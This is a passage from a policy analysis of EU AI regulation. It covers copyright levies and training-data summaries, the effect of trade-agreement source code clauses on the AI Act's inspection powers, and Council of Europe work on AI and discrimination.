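- It would in effect charge for ideas and styles, which copyright deliberately leaves free.
- It would need major changes to EU law and probably a new Europe-wide collecting body.

Senftleben justifies the levy partly by arguing that companies built these systems from authors' works. Quintais replies that this confuses payment for training with payment for output. The objection that the levy is a tax mainly shows that it doesn't belong in copyright law, not that it is a bad idea. Governments tax some activities to support others, and a tax would not have to match the harm to each author. Lawmakers put no levy in the AI Act. Despite his objections, Quintais thinks they should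 consider the proposal closely if they reform the law to pay authors fairly, and that future rules could include parts of it.

The economist Bertin Martens opposes making AI companies pay for training data. In *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, he argues that negotiating with millions of small web publishers would often cost more than the licences are worth, and that collective licensing would only pass the problem of tracking and valuing each work to an intermediary. He would let AI companies learn from everything they can lawfully access, and would use copyright to control what their models produce. The cost argument is strong against individual licences, and Quintais makes much of the same case against collective ones. It is weaker against Senftleben's levy, which does not require anyone to track individual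 works. It also does not address authors' worry that AI will replace them without copying any particular work.

### Funding and outside posts

In June 2025 the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a longer version of the argument about recital 106. According to a note in the paper, the think tank received support from Meta and Google for the research project, and Quintais worked with academic independence and followed the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity. The Lisbon Council lists him as a senior fellow. Senftleben discloses a post at a law firm.

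Meta and Google both develop AI models, so readers have reason to want this information, but it does not show that the argument is biased. Quintais had already made the same argument in November 2024 and January 2025, and the January article declared no competing interests.

On the day the brief came out, the news service MLex reported its conclusions and funding in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (Preiss, 2025). Quintais told MLex that lawmakers could delete recital 106 when they next simplified the law, or the Commission could clarify it in guidelines. That same day, about a dozen groups representing writers, musicians and performers asked Parliament for stronger safeguards. They argued that lawmakers had never designed the mining exceptions for copying on this scale. Martens later cited the brief when calling the rule on foreign training very contentious.

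### The rules in practice

The copyright chapter of the final code of practice commits signatories to train only on lawfully accessible data, to respect copyright owners' opt-outs and to prevent their models from reproducing protected works. Opting out should also not make owners harder to find in search engines.

The Commission's July 2025 template for training-data summaries covers all training data, whether or not copyright protects it. But for web data, companies need to list only the most relevant domains, and Martens notes that they can leave out small publishers. The illustrator with her own website may therefore still be unable to find out whether a company used her work. Quintais had a small part in the debate over the template. He disclosed that he had given feedback on a version proposed by Open Future and Mozilla that asked for a breakdown of data sources and the overall size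 of the training data.

Some members of Parliament wanted to go much further. According to Martens, a draft report from June 2025 on copyright and AI called for models to cover the entire press, which he thought would amount to compulsory licence fees for all press publishers. He also warned that if copyright law were reopened, a company that failed to disclose its data fully could be presumed to have used a work. This would help the illustrator more than the current summary does, because the company would have to show that it had not used her work.

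The standards for opt-outs that Quintais called for in 2023 were still missing three years later. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews, mostly with European projects that build open AI models. Unclear rules on text and data mining were these projects' biggest legal problem, and the lack of a standard way to read opt-outs made it worse. The Polish project PLLUM consists entirely of research institutions, so it could have tried to rely on the research exception and ignore opt-outs. It used the stricter Article 4 instead because businesses would also be able to use its model. The German project SOOFI started under the research exception and switched to Article 4 for much the same reason.

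## What came of its commissioned studies and Council of Europe work on fundamental rights?

In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (Irion, 2021) warned that source code clauses in trade agreements could stop the EU from inspecting AI systems. These clauses protect a foreign company's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, from government demands. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) commissioned the study from IViR.

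The EU was then supporting such a clause in e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Irion found that EU trade policy documents never mentioned AI and that the Commission had not explained how the clause would fit with its own plans to regulate AI.

### How a trade clause could block an inspection

In one of Irion's examples, a German consumer called Alice asks an American company's voice assistant to find her a soda maker. The assistant passes her profile to an online marketplace, which calculates a price for her. Another customer, Bob, gets the same machine for less. EU law allows personalised prices but forbids sex discrimination in consumer contracts, and nobody can tell from Alice's price alone whether her sex affected it. An authority would have to compare many customers' prices, which Irion thought it could do best through a standard interface that would let its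 computers query the pricing system at any time.

Suppose the EU passed a law requiring companies to provide such an interface, and the WTO clause was in force. On Irion's analysis, a dispute could go like this:

1. The United States complains on the company's behalf, because only governments can bring WTO cases.
2. The WTO's judges decide whether the law requires "access" to "source code". The EU's proposed clause defined neither term. Irion expected a broad reading that would cover algorithms written in code and the code of the interface itself.
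3. If they agree with that reading, the law breaches the clause even if it treats European and American companies alike.
4. The EU then has to rely on the general exceptions in the WTO's agreement on services. It can easily show that the law has a legitimate aim, such as enforcing consumer law.
5. It must also show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. The United States could suggest that companies audit themselves, or that authorities investigate after a complaint. The EU could not point to an international standard for outside audits, because none existed.
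6. Finally, the EU must show that it applies the law without arbitrary discrimination. It could fail here if, for example, it required audits by approved testing centres and most of those were in Europe.

Irion cited a 2015 count by Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, in which only one of 44 attempts to use exceptions of this kind had succeeded.

The second step is the most doubtful. An authority that queries an interface sees prices rather than code, so the judges might well decide that the law does not require access to source code. Irion acknowledged that the findings depended on a complex chain of legal interpretation and that nobody had practical experience with such clauses. The argument is much stronger for audits that require reading the code.

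The proposed clause had exceptions. Courts could still order access, competition authorities could demand it to remedy a violation, and companies could disclose code voluntarily in a commercial contract. But these exceptions mostly help authorities that already have a particular case to pursue, and do not clearly allow routine checks before a product goes on sale.

Irion gave the Commission two options. It could drop the clause until it had clarified the effects on EU digital policy, since copyright and trade secret law already protect source code. Or it could narrow the clause, either by limiting it to cases where governments force companies to hand over technology for dishonest commercial purposes, or by exempting rules on algorithmic accountability.

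### What the trade department asked for

Irion presented the findings to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The Commission was still drafting the AI Act at the time. In a press report on the study, *EU Artificial Intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says*, Stolton (2021) quoted the head of vzbv's Brussels office as saying that trade agreements must not hinder consumer-friendly regulation of algorithms.

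More than a year later, Irion asked the Commission's trade department for its legal assessments of source code clauses. The request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (Irion, 2022), covered documents from 2017 to 2022 and was partially successful. The news outlet Euractiv reported on the released papers in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*.

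One of the papers was an internal note dated 9 April 2021, less than two weeks before the Commission published its proposal. In it, the trade department thanked the digital policy department for changing the requirements on technical documentation and asked for more:

- The draft should no longer promise "full" access to source code, either to market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, or to the independent auditors who certify some high-risk systems.
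- Auditors should get the code only to assess whether a high-risk system complies with the Act.
- Both should have to keep the code confidential.

All these changes appeared in the proposal, according to a Euractiv report quoted at length in *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation. The trade department wanted to align the draft with the EU's new trade agreement with the United Kingdom. Irion had reproduced that agreement's source code clause in the study ten weeks earlier.

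Irion was therefore right that trade commitments could restrict AI law, and the restriction came from an agreement the EU had already made. But the study did not prevent the restriction, and the change went against what Irion wanted. The effect was milder than the study might have suggested, because officials kept access to source code and limited only the conditions for it. The trade department may have learned of the conflict from the study, but the study does not appear in the published extracts. Irion's clearest achievement was to make the episode public.

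A non-governmental organisation also had trouble getting these documents. In April 2023 it asked for the trade department's correspondence on the AI Act since April 2021. The Commission withheld all or part of four documents, saying that disclosure could weaken its position in trade negotiations. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released more of them in September 2024, after lawmakers had adopted the Act. The delay supports Irion's complaint that the EU makes trade policy with much less public debate than it allows on its own digital laws.

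The WTO agreement text that negotiators settled on in July 2024 had no source code clause, the provision that worried Irion most, but the main reason was probably that the United States had withdrawn its support for one in October 2023.

### Source code under the adopted Act

Article 74(13) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets market surveillance authorities access a high-risk system's source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. They must need the code to assess whether the system complies, and they must have exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. The 2021 proposal contained only the first condition. Member states were discussing this by spring 2022, when a note from the Council of the EU (2022) described amendments to clarify how far authorities should have access to data, "in particular the source code". The trade department was therefore not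 the only reason the final rule is narrow.

The Act allows other kinds of access more readily. Authorities can get the data used to develop a high-risk system, where appropriate through an interface. This is close to the inspection that Irion wanted to keep possible, but it would not help Alice. The Act's scope is a bigger obstacle in her case than any trade clause, because the Act does not treat personalised prices for household goods as high-risk, so an authority could not use these powers to investigate the marketplace.

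The Commission has given itself detailed powers to inspect general-purpose models. In March, Bertuzzi's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (2026) reported that the draft procedural rules would have allowed it to examine source code, hosting infrastructure and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). The final rules, adopted on 20 July, provide for access through interfaces, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A broad source code clause at the WTO could have given the US government grounds to challenge such rules.

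### Why governments keep signing these clauses

Supporters of source code clauses worry about governments that demand a company's code as a condition of entering their market and then pass it to local competitors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made this argument in its 2020 response to the Commission's plans for AI. In a passage that Irion quotes, it warned that governments could use "algorithmic transparency" as an excuse. The Indian think tank CSEP similarly defends the clause in the EU's new agreement with India as protection for both sides' companies.

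Irion and seven other academics answered this argument in *Written evidence* (Jones, Collins and colleagues), a submission to a House of Lords inquiry that followed a workshop in September 2024. They said that the governments known for forcing disclosure had not signed treaties with these clauses. Companies also cannot normally enforce the clauses themselves. Experts still disagree about how much access auditors need to test an AI system properly, so restricting that access in a treaty is risky.

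This is a good reply to the claim that the clauses prevent forced disclosure now, but it is less convincing if the clauses are insurance. As Most Favoured Nation explains, many digital trade rules commit governments to continue what they already do, and become useful only if a later government changes its mind. Insurance against unlikely behaviour should have only small drawbacks, however, and the exceptions largely determine how large those drawbacks are. The exceptions differ a good deal between the agreements Irion studied and two newer ones described by Kushe (2026) in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*.

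| Agreement | What the clause protects | Main exceptions for public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), 2018 | Code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure |
| United States, Mexico and Canada, 2018 | Code of all software and the algorithms expressed in it | Specific investigations, inspections and court cases |
| EU and Japan, 2018 | Code of all software, including software inside products | Competition and intellectual property cases |
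| EU and United Kingdom, 2020 | Code of all software | Court orders, competition cases and the safety of users online |
| India and United Kingdom, 2025 | Code and the algorithms in it, but not descriptions of them in documentation | Investigations and court cases, with "algorithmic accountability" named explicitly |
| EU and India, text published in 2026 | Code of all software, including software inside products | Investigations, inspections, court cases and competition cases |

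Kushe, who advises on trade at Deloitte in India but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the EU-India clause leaves Indian regulators unable to audit high-risk systems before they spread. Kushe contrasts this with the EU, which can inspect systems under Article 74. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Article 74(13) also requires a reasoned request about a particular system. India could probably adopt a similar rule under the exception for inspections, but it would have more difficulty with the kind of permanent monitoring Irion proposed for Alice's marketplace.

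Whichever reading is right, the EU did not follow Irion's advice to exempt rules on algorithmic accountability. The British agreement with India came closer. Britain signed it after the House of Lords had received the academics' evidence, but that evidence was not the only possible source of the agreement's exception for investigations, because the North American agreement of 2018 already had an explicit one. The EU and India had not yet signed or ratified their own agreement when the law firm CMS wrote *EU India FTA commercial and tech contracting*, and the text could still change.

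The European Parliament has moved closer to Irion's position. Its resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, called for digital trade agreements to "preserve the technical access needed by regulators to enforce the AI Act". Parliament also wanted civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms, and any WTO text on e-commerce to leave room for democratic control of AI.

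The resolution is close in substance to the study, but it came five years later and does not bind the Commission. By then, other groups were making the same case. *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argued that a source code clause in that agreement could make the AI Act harder to enforce. The EU needs Parliament's consent for such agreements, and Parliament had voted on the Singapore deal only six months before it passed the resolution.

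### The 2018 study on discrimination

Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (published 2019) for the Council of Europe in 2018, while affiliated with both IViR and Radboud University in Nijmegen. The study opposed a single set of rules for AI because AI's uses are too varied. A bank that sets interest rates and a police force that predicts crime raise different problems, so the study recommended considering separate rules for each sector.

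The EU chose a general law anyway, but the Act is a compromise between a general law and sector-specific rules. It lists certain uses as high-risk, then applies largely the same requirements to all of them, whether the system is used by a bank or an employer. The list includes several of the study's examples, such as choosing job applicants, assessing consumers' credit and deciding who gets public benefits. These examples were common in the debate, so the overlap is weak evidence of the study's influence.

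Zuiderveen Borgesius later took a fairly positive view of this compromise. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), he and Veale thought that different rules for different levels of risk made sense, but criticised other parts of the proposal.

The Act deals with some of the study's other concerns. The study warned that AI systems can learn from biased human decisions, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and try to correct it. The study also called for equality bodies to enforce existing law better, and the Act lets them obtain documentation about high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, which will delay these improvements.

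Discrimination law mostly protects people on listed grounds such as skin colour or sex, but an AI system can sort people into groups that match none of them. Suppose a lender's system finds that people who apply late at night repay less often, and it charges them more. If those applicants are no more likely than others to belong to a protected group, discrimination law will usually not help them, even if the result is unfair. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk and would require the lender's system to meet standards on data and human oversight, but it does not prohibit the higher price. It also does not generally treat personalised shop prices as high-risk, although the study warned that they could lead some groups to consistently pay more.

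### Expert committees in Strasbourg

The study did not persuade the EU to regulate by sector, but its author, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, continued to advise the Council of Europe. In February 2024, he joined a committee mandated to draft a recommendation on AI, equality and discrimination by 2025, according to *Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius advises Council of Europe on AI and discrimination* (2024), an announcement by iHub, a Radboud research centre. The announcement mentions the earlier study, but by then his advisory work was more Nijmegen's contribution than IViR's.

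Helberger sat on a different committee, on generative AI and freedom of expression. The Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2024) lists seven representatives of member states and six independent experts, including Helberger and staff from the campaign groups Access Now and Article 19. Haroon Sheikh, of the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, was one of the state representatives. The list does not assign drafting work, so it cannot show which parts of the committee's text came from Helberger. It would be a mistake to treat that text as an IViR proposal, because the committee's thirteen members came from governments, universities, companies and campaign groups.

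The Council of Europe adopted the resulting guidance note in December 2025, a year and a half after the EU adopted the AI Act, so the note could not have influenced the original law. *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study led by Helberger and the communication scholar Claes de Vreese, appeared in June 2026, a month after the final negotiations on the AI Omnibus and too late to influence that amendment. Both texts could still influence how regulators interpret the rules or how lawmakers next revise them.

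None of this work creates legal duties. A Council of Europe recommendation does not compel governments to act, and guidance notes and studies have even less formal weight. News organisations can likewise ignore the Council of Europe's 2023 guidelines on AI in journalism without breaking the law. Its treaties, such as the 2024 convention on AI, are binding, but only on the states and organisations that ratify them.
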